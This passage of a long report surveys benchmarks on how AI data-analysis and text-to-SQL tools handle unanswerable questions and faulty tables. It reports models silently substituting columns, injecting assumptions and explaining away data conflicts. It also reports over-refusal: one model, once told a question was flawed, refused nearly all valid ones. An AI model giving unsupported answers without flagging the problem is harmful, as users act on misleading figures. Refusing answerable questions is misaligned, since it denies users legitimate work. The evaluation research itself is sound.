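| Orders 5 and 6 | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| Order 6, its customer and its list price | Fail | Pass | 1/3 |

Exact-match scoring therefore marks some answers wrong that most users would accept. The more lenient Spider 2.0 rule can accept answers that users can't interpret. If a query for February sales returns 500, 650, 750 and 1,100 in four unlabeled columns, it passes whichever of these totals the reference contains, even though the user can't tell which figure to use.

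BIRD also offers Soft F1, an experimental score for a smaller set of 500 questions. According to documentation from CVS Health, Soft F1 compares results row by row and gives partial credit for matching cells. In the last row of the table above, one of the three cells belongs in the answer, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5. On the SQLite version of the questions, GPT-4 scored 47.8% by exact match and 52.7% by Soft F1. The difference includes every kind of near miss, so it doesn't show how many answers failed only because of an extra column.

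Other scoring systems let the tester decide whether to penalize extra columns, or always penalize them. *SQLMorph* (2026) has a setting that either counts extra columns against precision or ignores them. *EvoSQL* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades SQL to give at most 4 out of 10 for "completeness" if the query selects columns nobody requested. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that scored 0% because it put unnecessary explanations around its SQL, which caused an error in the scoring program.

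Anyone comparing two tools by their published scores should check which rule and which version of the scoring program were used. For example, xlang-ai corrected Spider 2.0's scoring program in October 2025 and updated the affected results.

### Which additions are useful?

Some unrequested information makes an answer safer to use. The medical-forms task in GDP.xlsx requires the model to mention that one form has no arthritis field, although the user asked only which fields to use. Someone who asks for February sales needs to know that the tool selected sales by order date. A measure based on length, like the one Borisov and colleagues used, would count both notes as excess.

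Preference training might discourage such notes. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers in their tests. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without this warning than with it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried it. This is only indirect evidence about tables. Reward models may score a note such as "by order date" differently, because it specifies exactly what the program did, while a general expression of doubt gives the user little information.

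A workable test for any addition is to ask whether the user can check it against the data or the program, and whether the user might misread the requested result without it. An addition should stay only if it passes on both counts. Suppose a tool answers "500" to the question about February sales and adds three remarks:

| Addition | Can the user check it? | Could the user misread 500 without it? | Keep it? |
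|---|---|---|---|
| "This is the amount paid, by order date." | Yes | Yes, since other choices give 650, 750 or 1,100 | Yes |
| "The average order brought in 125." | Yes | No | No |
| "Sales often dip after the holidays." | Not from this table | No | No |

The answer to the second question depends on the reader. Staff who use the same written definition of sales every month may not need the first remark, but a new colleague probably does.

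A tester can replace this judgement with a small experiment. One group sees the answer with the remark and another sees it without. Both are then asked whether the 500 includes an order that a customer placed in February and the company shipped in March. The correct answer is yes, because order 5 is counted by its order date. The remark is useful if the group that saw it answers correctly more often. The average of 125 would not help anyone answer this question.

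Precision and recall can then measure the remarks separately from the result. Here the tool gave the one remark the user needed, so recall is 100%, but only one of its three remarks was useful, so precision is 33%. Keeping remarks outside the requested table also prevents a program that later reads the table from mistaking them for data.

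## What do models do when the data cannot answer the question?

"What is our profit margin by region?" is an ordinary business question, but the orders table can't answer it. A profit margin is the share of revenue left after costs:

$$
\text{margin} = \frac{\text{revenue} - \text{costs}}{\text{revenue}}
$$

The table shows what customers paid and contains no costs. A model can still write a program that runs:

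```python
t = df.groupby("region")[["paid", "list_price"]].sum()
result = t["paid"] / t["list_price"]
```

The program returns 0.97 for the North and 0.43 for the South, and a tool without checks would report them as margins of 97% and 43%. Both are valid percentages, and 43% looks like a normal margin.

The figures actually show how much of the list price customers have paid. The North has collected 340 out of 350, because Ames got a small discount. The South has collected 450 out of 1,050, mainly because Dunn has not paid for order 6. Excluding that order, the South has collected 82% of the list price.

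The real margins depend on costs that the user would have to supply. The table below shows two possibilities, assuming that the company has not yet spent anything on order 6:

| If goods cost | Margin in the North | Margin in the South |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of list price | 38% | 27% |
| 90% of list price | 7% | −10% |

The South could be making a profit or a loss. A good reply would point out that the table has no cost data and ask whether another file does. It could also report the 97% and 43% with an accurate label, such as "share of list price paid".

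### How models fill the gap

In the profit example, a related column replaced the missing one. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the same substitution in *TrustDABench* after damaging files so that they no longer supported an answer. One question asked for each business unit's completion rate, which is the number of completed tasks divided by a target. After the researchers deleted the column of targets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro divided by the number of submitted tasks instead and returned a ranking with two units at 100%.

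Another question was which stores had the oldest and the longest-serving staff in each month. The workbook originally had one sheet for each month from January to October, but the researchers merged them into a single sheet with no month column. GPT-5.5 detected that the months were missing, but then grouped employees by the month the company had hired them. Its answer covered 2017 to 2025 and addressed a different question.

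A model can also assume a value or a rule, for example that goods cost 70% of their list price. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a text-to-SQL benchmark with flawed questions, calls this "assumption injection". In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, the user wanted the average total score in a staff evaluation, but the researchers had deleted the total scores from the data. Gemini averaged four partial scores and used the result as the total. It reported a mean of 3.16 and rated 16% of staff as high performers. In the original file, the mean was above 3.9 and more than half of the staff were high performers.

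An assumption does much less harm if the user can see it. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents behave in everyday tasks, classifies agents that state their assumptions separately from agents that treat them as facts. *DUET* (2026) recommends that when a spreadsheet is missing a value, the model should put its assumption in a labelled cell, make the formulas depend on that cell, and mention the assumption in its reply. If the model assumes that goods cost 70% of list price and the user knows the figure is 60%, the user then has to correct only one cell.

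A model might also fill a gap with outside knowledge, such as a typical margin for the industry or, for a blank cell, a fact it learned in training. The user can't check such a value against the file. None of the ten failures that Shi and colleagues describe in detail was of this kind, but ten selected cases can't show how common it is.

Filling a blank is more defensible when the table contains evidence for the missing value. *Auto-Fill* (2026), a paper on predicting missing values, gives two examples. In one, a missing character name appears in the web address of the character's picture. In the other, every column of a ranking contains 1, 2 and 3 exactly once, so a column that has only 1 and 2 must be missing a 3. Nothing in the orders table would let a model work out costs.

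Finally, a model can treat partial records as complete. Suppose the orders table had a cost column with 250 for order 3 and a blank for order 4. By default, pandas skips blanks when it adds up a column, which has the same effect as counting order 4's cost as zero. The South's costs then come to 250 and its margin to 44%. If order 4 cost 100, the true margin is 22%.

The model may also receive only part of a query's result. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives the example of a database that finds 343 accounts but returns only the first 100, along with the total. A model that counts the rows will report 100. If the user then asks how many accounts meet a further condition, and 12 of the 100 rows do, the true number could be anywhere from 12 to 255, because any of the other 243 accounts might meet it too. A model can report this range, but only if the result shows that rows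 are missing.

Qwen3.6-27B made a more extreme mistake of this type in TrustDABench. The task was to count the people who appeared in both of two files, but one file was missing. The model detected this and still answered zero. The correct answer was 30 before the researchers removed the file.

### Why error messages don't protect the user

Databases reliably reject queries that name tables or columns that don't exist. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 500 queries for an Oracle database without seeing the schema, and 488 failed with an error message. The researchers read 50 of the failures and found invented tables or columns in 41, such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY` where the real table was `ORDERS`.

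Real tools show the model the schema to prevent such errors. But a model that can see the column names can choose `list_price` from the start instead of inventing a column called `cost`, which raises no error.

If the model does write a query with a missing column, the retry loop can hide the problem by substituting another column, as it did in the first section when `paid` replaced a missing `profit` column. Some text-to-SQL systems make this substitution an explicit step. The repair prompt in *Post-SQLFix* (2026) contains the invalid name, a list of possible replacements and an instruction to use one of them. The prompt is for cases where a suitable column exists, such as when the model wrote `amount` for a column called `paid`. If the model wrote `cost`, no replacement is suitable, and the system has to detect this before it offers any.

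The check that follows a repair usually can't distinguish the two cases. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) keeps a repaired query if it runs without an error and returns a result, so the program that divides `paid` by `list_price` would pass.

Some systems also retry when a query runs without an error. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) tests a method that asks the model for a new query whenever the result is empty or contains NULL, which is how SQL marks a missing value. This catches many faulty queries. But if the user asks when order 6 shipped and the table has no date for it, NULL is the right result, and the system would still ask for a new query.

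*Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes a system that writes queries for databases that don't use SQL. It retries failed queries and reports what went wrong if every attempt fails. The report helps only in that case, and one of the attempts usually succeeds if the model substitutes another column for the missing one.

Missing values are harder to notice than missing columns, because a schema lists columns but not values, and a query for an absent value runs without error. In *Query Carefully* (2025), a text-to-SQL study of unanswerable questions, a model recognised only 30% of the questions about absent values as unanswerable. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to 50% at best.

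### Damaging the data on purpose

Earlier tests, such as DataAgent, included some questions that did not fit the data. Shi and colleagues made such questions a main subject of TrustDABench, published in August 2026. They took questions with known answers from two existing benchmarks about CSV and Excel files and damaged the files in seven ways. The examples in the table show how each would look in the orders data.

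| Damage | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary column does not exist | 396 | The user wants total payments, but `paid` is gone |
| Necessary values are blank | 282 | The payment for order 3 is blank |
| Two different columns have the same header | 208 | `paid` and `list_price` are both called "amount" |
| Two values conflict | 148 | Order 3 appears twice, with payments of 300 and 250 |
| Data for a later step is missing | 121 | The user wants the share of list price paid in the region with the highest payments, but `list_price` is gone |
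| A necessary file is missing | 32 | The user wants a comparison with 2025, but only the 2026 file is there |
| Labels that give the values their meaning are gone | 18 | Monthly sheets have become one sheet with no dates |

These add up to 1,205 unanswerable cases. The other 1,135 of the benchmark's 2,340 cases have harmless changes, such as reordered rows, and their original answers still hold.

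Language models did most of the work of building the benchmark. One chose a suitable kind of damage for each question, another edited the files, and a third checked that the answer could no longer be worked out from them. Ten human experts then reviewed the candidate cases and voted on whether each was valid. A case stayed in the benchmark only if at least 90% of the votes were yes, and about 86% of the candidates passed.

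The models under test could inspect the files and run Python code. A model judge then put each response into one of three groups:

- A full refusal declines to answer or asks for clarification, gives the right reason, and contains no concrete result. It scores 1.
- A partial refusal recognises the problem but gives a speculative or substitute answer anyway. It scores 0.5.
- Anything else counts as no refusal and scores 0. This includes refusals for the wrong reason and empty responses.

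The table shows the results, averaged over the two sets of questions. The first three columns of figures are rounded.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 15% | 68% | 24.21% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11% | 7% | 82% | 14.92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 9% | 82% | 13.58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 8% | 84% | 12.16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5% | 8% | 87% | 9.10% |
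| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 3% | 91% | 7.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 5% | 91% | 6.98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4% | 5% | 92% | 6.04% |

Even the best model fully refused only about one unanswerable question in six.

For one of the two sets, Shi and colleagues also examined the 3,695 responses in which the model did not refuse to answer. In 74.8% of them, the model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning any problem. The rest included empty responses, analyses that ran out of steps, and cases in which the model noticed the problem and carried on. The model gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem in about 61% of all responses to these questions, including refusals in the total.

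### Conflicts are almost invisible

The eight models did much worse when the data contradicted itself than when information was missing. They averaged 16.49% for missing information and 0.46% for conflicting values or headers, and none scored above 1.54% on the conflicts.

Conflicting records are easy to miss, even in a simple sum. One ledger recorded how many range hoods a company had launched. The researchers added a second record for one hood model, identical to the first except that the quantity was 25 instead of 43. The total should be either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record is correct. Claude Sonnet 5 added up the column and answered 1,176, which counts both. Its code was what a programmer would normally write and gave no sign of a problem.

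Duplicate headers cause a problem in pandas. If a file has two columns called "Total Score", pandas renames the second one "Total Score.1". GPT-5.5 compared two such columns, found that they differed in 399 rows, and chose the one without the suffix because its name matched the question. But both columns had that name in the file, and the suffix shows only which one came second. The share of high performers was 58% in one column and 70% in the other.

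In this case GPT-5.5 found the conflict and explained it away. Similarly, GLM-5.2 noticed a duplicate row in carbon dioxide measurements, checked that all the values were numbers with no blanks, and included both contradictory readings in its calculation.

### How far to trust the score

TrustDABench can give a low score to a useful answer. One question asked for the average number of transactions and the average amount for 21 suppliers, after the researchers had blanked one supplier's amount. Gemini gave an average amount of $311,100, based on the other 20 suppliers, and did not mention the blank, which deserves a low score. But a model that gave the same average and named the supplier whose amount was missing would score only 0.5, although many users would find that answer more helpful than a refusal.

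Other researchers define unanswerable questions differently. In *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026) wrote questions about World Bank statistics, which often lack figures for some countries. They distinguish missing data, which makes a question unanswerable, from partial data, which still allows a sum or an average. They left the partial cases out of their experiment, so they didn't have to decide what a correct answer should include.

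The disagreement affects up to 282 of the 1,205 cases, those with blank values. The 208 cases with duplicate headers are ambiguous under the definitions in the first section, because each column gives a possible answer and the user could say in a few words which one they meant. This doesn't make the scoring unfair, because TrustDABench accepts a request for clarification as a full refusal.

The score also covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't penalise a model that refuses questions it could answer. The answerable half of the benchmark provides a partial check. There, Shi and colleagues measured how often a harmless change led to a wrong answer on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 9.1%. GPT-5.5, the best at refusing, came sixth at 13.2%. Every model had the most trouble with added rows clearly marked as summaries, samples or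 checks, like the "Total" row in the earlier spreadsheet example.

Shi and colleagues found that describing such damage in the prompt raised refusal scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but the scores remained low. They conclude that a model needs to check its evidence throughout the analysis, since a prompt can't list everything that might be wrong with a file.

Newer versions of several of these models have appeared since the test. GDP.xlsx covers some of them and includes requests with false premises. But its overall scores combine those requests with other difficulties, so they can't show whether the newest models are better at recognising unanswerable questions.

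### When faulty data still has an answer

Refusing to answer isn't always the right response to a fault in the data. If a patient's body mass index is missing but their height and weight are recorded, a program can calculate the index from those. If a taxi ride has a negative fare, an analyst can leave that ride out of the average.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether models handle such faults correctly. They recruited 12 data science experts, who supplied clean tables and questions. Other experts then wrote programs that damaged the tables in five ways, changing at most 10% of the rows:

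- missing values
- obviously bad values, such as −1 or "TEST"
- implausible extremes, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another
- contradictions, such as a journey that ends before it starts.

The benchmark has 2,980 versions of 53 tasks, with tables of different sizes. Each damaged table still has one correct answer, but a model that calculates without dealing with the fault will get a wrong answer or an error.

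The table shows how often four of the nine models were correct when they could run Python code. Each model's prompt also included the whole data table and a warning about all five kinds of fault.

| Model | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Extremes | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |
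| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 39.6% | 47.2% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 48.2% |

o4-mini made no mistakes on clean tables, but its accuracy averaged about 62% across five kinds of fault in damaged tables, a drop of 38 points. Gu and colleagues emphasise a 59% fall, which applies only to contradictions, the model's worst category. When values were missing, it got about half of the questions wrong, despite the warning.

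The models were better at leaving out bad rows than at recovering values. With code, o4-mini was correct in 68% of the cases that required dropping rows and 45% of those that required working out or replacing a value. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 67% and 31%. Gu and colleagues found that models with code often applied a standard routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without working out what was wrong. The `dropna()` line that removed order 6 from the orders table is one such routine, and it gives the right answer only when the missing value cannot be recovered.

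### Finding a fault and handling it

A model may fail on a damaged table because it doesn't detect the fault, or because it detects the fault but handles it incorrectly. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. For 154 damaged tables from RADAR, human reviewers identified every fault that could affect the answer and decided how to handle it. Each model answered the same questions with the original table, with a table in which the relevant faults were marked, and with a repaired table.

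| Model, with code | Original table | Faults marked | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

Marking the faults raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, though the samples were too small to be sure of that gain. Repairing the faults added another 39 to 59 points. The models could clearly do the calculations, and most of their remaining errors came from how they handled a fault after its location was marked.

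The experiment probably exaggerates how much of this is poor judgement, because a repaired table also saves the model some programming, such as converting "22 lbs" into a number. But the result still suggests that a tool that highlights suspicious cells won't solve the problem unless someone also decides what to do with them.

The models were also unreliable at finding the faults, and their success depended on where the faults were in the table. Zhang and colleagues moved the faulty rows without changing anything that affected the answer. When GPT-5 Mini inspected the table without code, it found all the relevant faulty rows in 44% of tables when those rows were near the top and in 61% when they were near the bottom. For Qwen Plus, the figures were 61% and 73%. The differences were smaller when the models used code, and could be due to chance.

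The researchers used this finding to build a more careful procedure. A model inspects five copies of the table, each with the rows in a different random order, and the system combines its reports. The model then checks each suspected fault against the table and, guided by its instructions, decides whether to correct the value, drop the row or leave it alone. It answers the question after completing these checks.

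This raised the accuracy of five models by 4 to 19 percentage points across all 313 tables in the RADAR subset. The newest of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rose from 59.7% to 67.7%, so about a third of its answers were still wrong. The gain for GPT-5 Mini was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Handling faulty rows remained the weaker step even when the model had found them all. Qwen Plus found every relevant faulty row over its five inspections in 111 of the reviewed tables, but gave the right answer for 72 of those tables (65%).

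More inspections also produced more false alarms. Thirteen of the reviewed tables had no fault that mattered to the question, but Qwen Plus reported at least one fault in ten of those thirteen.

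## Can a tool learn to refuse without refusing good questions?

A tool that refused every question would avoid unsupported answers but be useless. Over-refusal means declining a question that the data can answer. For example, a tool should decline to calculate a profit margin from the orders table, but it shouldn't decline to total the payments by region just because order 6 has no ship date. The refusal score in TrustDABench doesn't penalise over-refusal.

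### Flawed questions and their originals

*PremiseSQL* tests for both problems by pairing each of 1,800 database questions from Spider and BIRD with a flawed version, usually reworded by GPT-5.1. For example, "What is the total of paid for orders placed in February?" might become "What were February sales?" A model and then human reviewers checked the rewritten questions, and only about 15% of 15,192 candidates passed both checks. A good tool should write a query for the original and either decline the flawed version or ask for clarification, while a tool that declines both hasn't recognised the flaw.

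Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions with each of three prompts. The plain prompt is a request for SQL and a reason, and it allows the model to leave the SQL empty. The second adds a warning that the question may contain errors and an instruction to assess its validity first. The third includes a statement that the question is flawed, which is false for the original questions.

| Prompt | Flaws detected | Originals for which the model wrote SQL | Originals answered correctly |
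|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.9% | 98.8% | 71.3% |
| Warns of possible errors | 67.2% | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| States that the question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% | 39.9% |

The last column covers the 1,726 originals whose reference query gave a reliable result. The SQL the models wrote was about equally accurate with every prompt, so correct answers fell mainly because the models refused more often.

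With the plain prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49% of the flaws, up from 28% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%, up from 26% for GPT-5.4.

The averages hide large differences between models, as these five examples show:

| Model | Warned: flaws detected | Warned: SQL for originals | Told of a flaw: flaws detected | Told of a flaw: SQL for originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
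| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.7% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.3% | 73.7% | 96.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.8% | 45.5% | 97.8% | 14.9% |

The paired originals matter most for a model like Qwen3.5-397B. When told that the question was flawed, it detected 97% of the flaws but also refused nearly all of the originals, so it was just following the prompt. A test without the originals would have missed this and made the model look excellent.

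A model can detect most flaws and still answer most good questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But when told of a flaw, it called about 30% of the original questions invalid and still wrote SQL for most of those. A user would then see a usable query next to an unfounded objection.

Half of the questions in PremiseSQL are flawed, which is probably more than most tools receive. *Query Carefully* cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions had problems. If 20 of every 100 questions are flawed, the models' average refusal rates give roughly these numbers:

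| Prompt | Flawed questions declined, out of 20 | Good questions declined, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 1 |
| Warns of possible errors | 13 | 8 |
| States that the question is flawed | 19 | 38 |

Compared with the plain prompt, the warning prevents nine misleading answers and causes seven unnecessary refusals. Most people would probably accept that trade-off. Stating that the question is flawed prevents six more misleading answers but adds 30 unnecessary refusals, so it makes sense only if a misleading answer does about five times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal.

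Some of these refusals may be reasonable. PremiseSQL treats every original question as valid, but Xu and colleagues found BIRD questions with two valid readings. If a model objects to such a question, PremiseSQL counts it as an over-refusal.

### Which flaws do models notice?

PremiseSQL has nine kinds of flaw, with 200 questions for each. The table shows how often the models detected them when warned of possible errors, with examples from the orders table:

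| Flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The question contradicts itself | "Which orders have a date before 10 January and after 20 February?" | 97% |
| The question conflicts with the schema | "What is the total refund in each region?" | 92% |
| SQL cannot do the task | "Forecast the payments for March." | 90% |
| The answer needs outside knowledge | "Which customers are bigger than their main competitor?" | 86% |
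| A concept has no clear match in the data | "Which customers are the most loyal?" | 76% |
| A condition is missing | "Which orders were over the limit?" | 61% |
| The model's copy of the schema is incomplete | "What is the total of paid?", with `paid` left out of the schema | 59% |
| A phrase is ambiguous | "What were February sales?" | 24% |
| The task is unclear | "Look at the customers in the South." | 19% |

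Models detected contradictions about four times as often as ambiguities. A contradiction is visible in the question or the schema, but a model has to identify a second reading to detect an ambiguity. The models in ABISS detected about half of the ambiguous questions, perhaps because "ambiguous" was one of three labels they had to choose from.

The two rows about missing columns show that models nearly always noticed when a reworded question asked for something the database didn't have, but noticed much less often when the question stayed the same and the researchers hid part of the schema. The second case is closer to the deleted columns in TrustDABench.

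The row about forecasts applies only to SQL. A Python program can fit a trend to past payments, so a dataframe tool that followed the same rule would refuse questions it could answer when there is enough data for a forecast.

The researchers had two other models classify 8,000 cases in which a model missed a flaw. In 72.6% of them, the model had added its own assumption, such as that "sales" means `paid`. In another 10.8%, it had misused the evidence, typically by treating a few sample rows as the whole database.

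Telling the model of a flaw changed the kind of mistake it made. Injected assumptions fell from 81% of failures with the plain prompt to 31%, while misused evidence rose from 1.5% to 58%. For example, a model that has seen only the first five rows of the orders table might decline a question about Dunn because "there is no such customer".

A tool that refuses for the wrong reason can send the user looking for the wrong file. When told of a flaw, the models detected 93% of flaws but correctly explained only 79%.

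The models usually acted on their own classification of a question. With the two stronger prompts, they wrote SQL for 99.9% of the flawed questions they had classified as valid, and completely declined to answer 94% of those they had classified as invalid. The main weakness is therefore in classifying the questions, and instructing the models to follow their classifications more strictly would change little.

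### Adding rules and examples to the prompt

An instruction to watch for errors leaves the model to work out what counts as an error. *Query Carefully* describes a more specific prompt for a cancer research database with 25 tables. The prompt contains the schema, rules about which questions to decline, and examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The system handles each question in four steps:

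1. It searches a collection of questions for the ones most similar to the user's.
2. It adds up to five examples of each kind to the prompt, with the correct SQL or the reply "unanswerable question".
3. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, returns either a query or that same reply.
4. The system runs the query, if there is one.

The same model call decides whether to refuse and writes the SQL. This is simpler than adding a separate classifier, but nothing independent checks the decision.

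The researchers wrote 80 unanswerable questions, ten for each of eight types. With the rules alone, the model recognised 37% of them. With examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, it recognised close to 80%. Answerable examples alone helped more than unanswerable examples alone, with average detection rates of 49% and 43%. They may make unanswerable questions easier to recognise by showing the model what the database can answer.

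Adding unanswerable examples to the prompt did not appear to make the model refuse more answerable questions. On 99 answerable questions, its accuracy was about 50% with the rules alone and about 60% with answerable examples, and it stayed about the same when the prompt also included unanswerable examples.

The model was nearly perfect at detecting questions about missing columns, questions outside the database's subject, and questions that no query could answer. But it recognised only 30% of the questions in which one word fitted several columns. It usually picked one of the columns and wrote the query.

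The test probably overstates how well this would work for a new tool. The unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80 questions, with only the question under test removed, so they could include similar questions of the same type. A company would first have to collect such questions from its own users.

### Reading the model's internal state

A problem may show up in a model's internal calculations but not be apparent from its written response. As the model processes a question, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Researchers can train a small additional network, called a probe, to make predictions from these numbers.

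*LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to decide whether a text-to-SQL system should answer a question. The main model reads the schema and the question, and the probe uses hidden states from one of the main model's middle layers to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system refuses before the model writes any SQL. The check adds about two milliseconds.

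Ren and colleagues trained the probe, which has 19 million parameters, on about 300 labelled examples in ten minutes. Much of what the probe does is filter out irrelevant parts of the schema, because a long schema can hide the one detail that makes a question unanswerable. A simpler probe without this ability scored 70% on one test, compared with 87% for the full version.

Over four datasets, the probe had an average F1 score of 88.5% with Llama 3.1 and 88.8% with Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's chat model, which received only a prompt, averaged 83.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of refusals that were justified, with recall, the share of bad questions that the system refused. One of the four datasets tests reading comprehension, not SQL.

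F1 can make over-refusal look less serious than it is. If half of the questions are bad, a system that refuses everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. On medical questions from the TriageSQL dataset, the probe for Qwen3 had 99.8% recall but only 77.2% precision. Combined with its overall accuracy of 85%, these figures imply that it refused about 30% of the answerable questions. A different threshold would reduce this share but let more bad questions through.

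The probe also sometimes underestimates the problem when a column's name is close to what the user wants. Ren and colleagues give the example of revenue and gross profit, which is much like using `paid` to answer a question about profit. The probe may therefore miss the substitutions most likely to mislead users.

The probe needs access to the model's hidden states, so it can't work with a commercial model that returns only text. Ren and colleagues had to retrain it for each new area of use. And because it uses only the question and the schema, it can't detect a problem that appears only in the rows, such as a blank payment for order 3.

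### Refusing when confidence is low

A tool can check its answer instead of the question. It writes a query, estimates the chance that the query is correct, and withholds the result if the estimate is too low. This could catch mistakes in the query as well as bad questions.

Two measures describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of questions that the tool answers. The error rate among answered questions, which researchers call selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong:

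$$
\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{questions answered}}
$$

Suppose a tool writes queries for ten questions, with these confidence scores:

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

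If the tool answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 40%. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers the first five questions and gets one wrong:

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 29% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.91 | 20% | 0% | 4 |

No threshold is best for everyone. Someone exploring the data might choose 0.60, while someone preparing accounts might prefer 0.91 and do the remaining work by hand. If the scores separated right from wrong answers perfectly, the tool could answer the six questions it gets right and refuse the rest.

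How well the method works therefore depends on the confidence score. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes ways to estimate confidence, including asking the model to rate its own, comparing queries it generates for the same question, using the probabilities it assigns to its words, and running the query. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) compared several of these on Spider and BIRD. The table gives some of its results for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct query gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

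| Source of the confidence score | Ranking score | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 58.4% | 52.0 points |
| Share of repeated queries with the same result | 76.3% | 20.7 points |
| Token probabilities, adjusted for SQL | 83.1% | 10.0 points |

The model's stated confidence was far too high. The best method used token probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to write each piece of text. The researchers ignored pieces that don't affect the result, such as extra spaces, and combined the probabilities of equivalent ones, such as `select` and `SELECT`. Without these adjustments, the method did about as well for this model as comparing repeated queries.

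Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had more success with a separate model that judged each query. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and Richardson evaluated the one it wrote most often, which was correct 45% of the time. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than chance, with a ranking score of exactly 50%. Agreement between the eight queries scored 67.5%.

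A judge then read the question, the schema, the background notes and the query, but not the query's result. GPT-4o scored 77.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.6%. They made different mistakes, and combining their scores gave 82.2%.

Richardson chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For a score that combined the judges with the other signals, the results were:

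| Target error rate | Coverage | Actual error rate among answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

Without a threshold, the system would give about 45 right answers and 55 wrong ones per 100 questions. With the 30% target, it gives about 21 right answers and 6 wrong ones. It avoids most of the errors but withholds more than half of the right answers. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a better one would start with fewer errors, so it could answer more questions at the same target.

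Asking the model to check its own work was much less useful. After one round of review and revision, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, and its stated confidence was at least 90% for 99% of its queries.

### A familiar database makes refusal easier

A company that uses the same database every day can train its own checker on past queries. Richardson trained several on 6,400 queries labelled as correct or wrong. Their ranking scores were about 77% to 80% on databases from their training, but only 66% to 67% on new ones. On familiar databases, a simple checker that didn't call a language model could answer 21% of questions at the 20% error target, compared with 9% for GPT-4o as judge and 1% for agreement between queries.

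Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, found a similar difference with older models. Their confidence score came from the point in the query where the model was least certain, and a statistical method then chose which queries to reject. The results for T5-3B, a model they had trained to write SQL, were:

| Test | Wrong queries caught | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
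|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, same database as in training | 92% | 71% of questions | 63% of questions |
| Databases that were not in the training data | 82% | 71% of questions | 27% of questions |

On the medical database, the system caught nearly all of the errors and rejected few correct answers. On new databases, it caught somewhat fewer errors and rejected more than half of the correct answers. A tool that accepts any uploaded spreadsheet is more like the second case.

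The medical test also included unanswerable questions, and the models caught these more often than they caught wrong queries for relevant questions. Coverage figures may not be comparable across these studies, because Somov and Tutubalina also use "coverage" for the share of wrong queries that the system catches.

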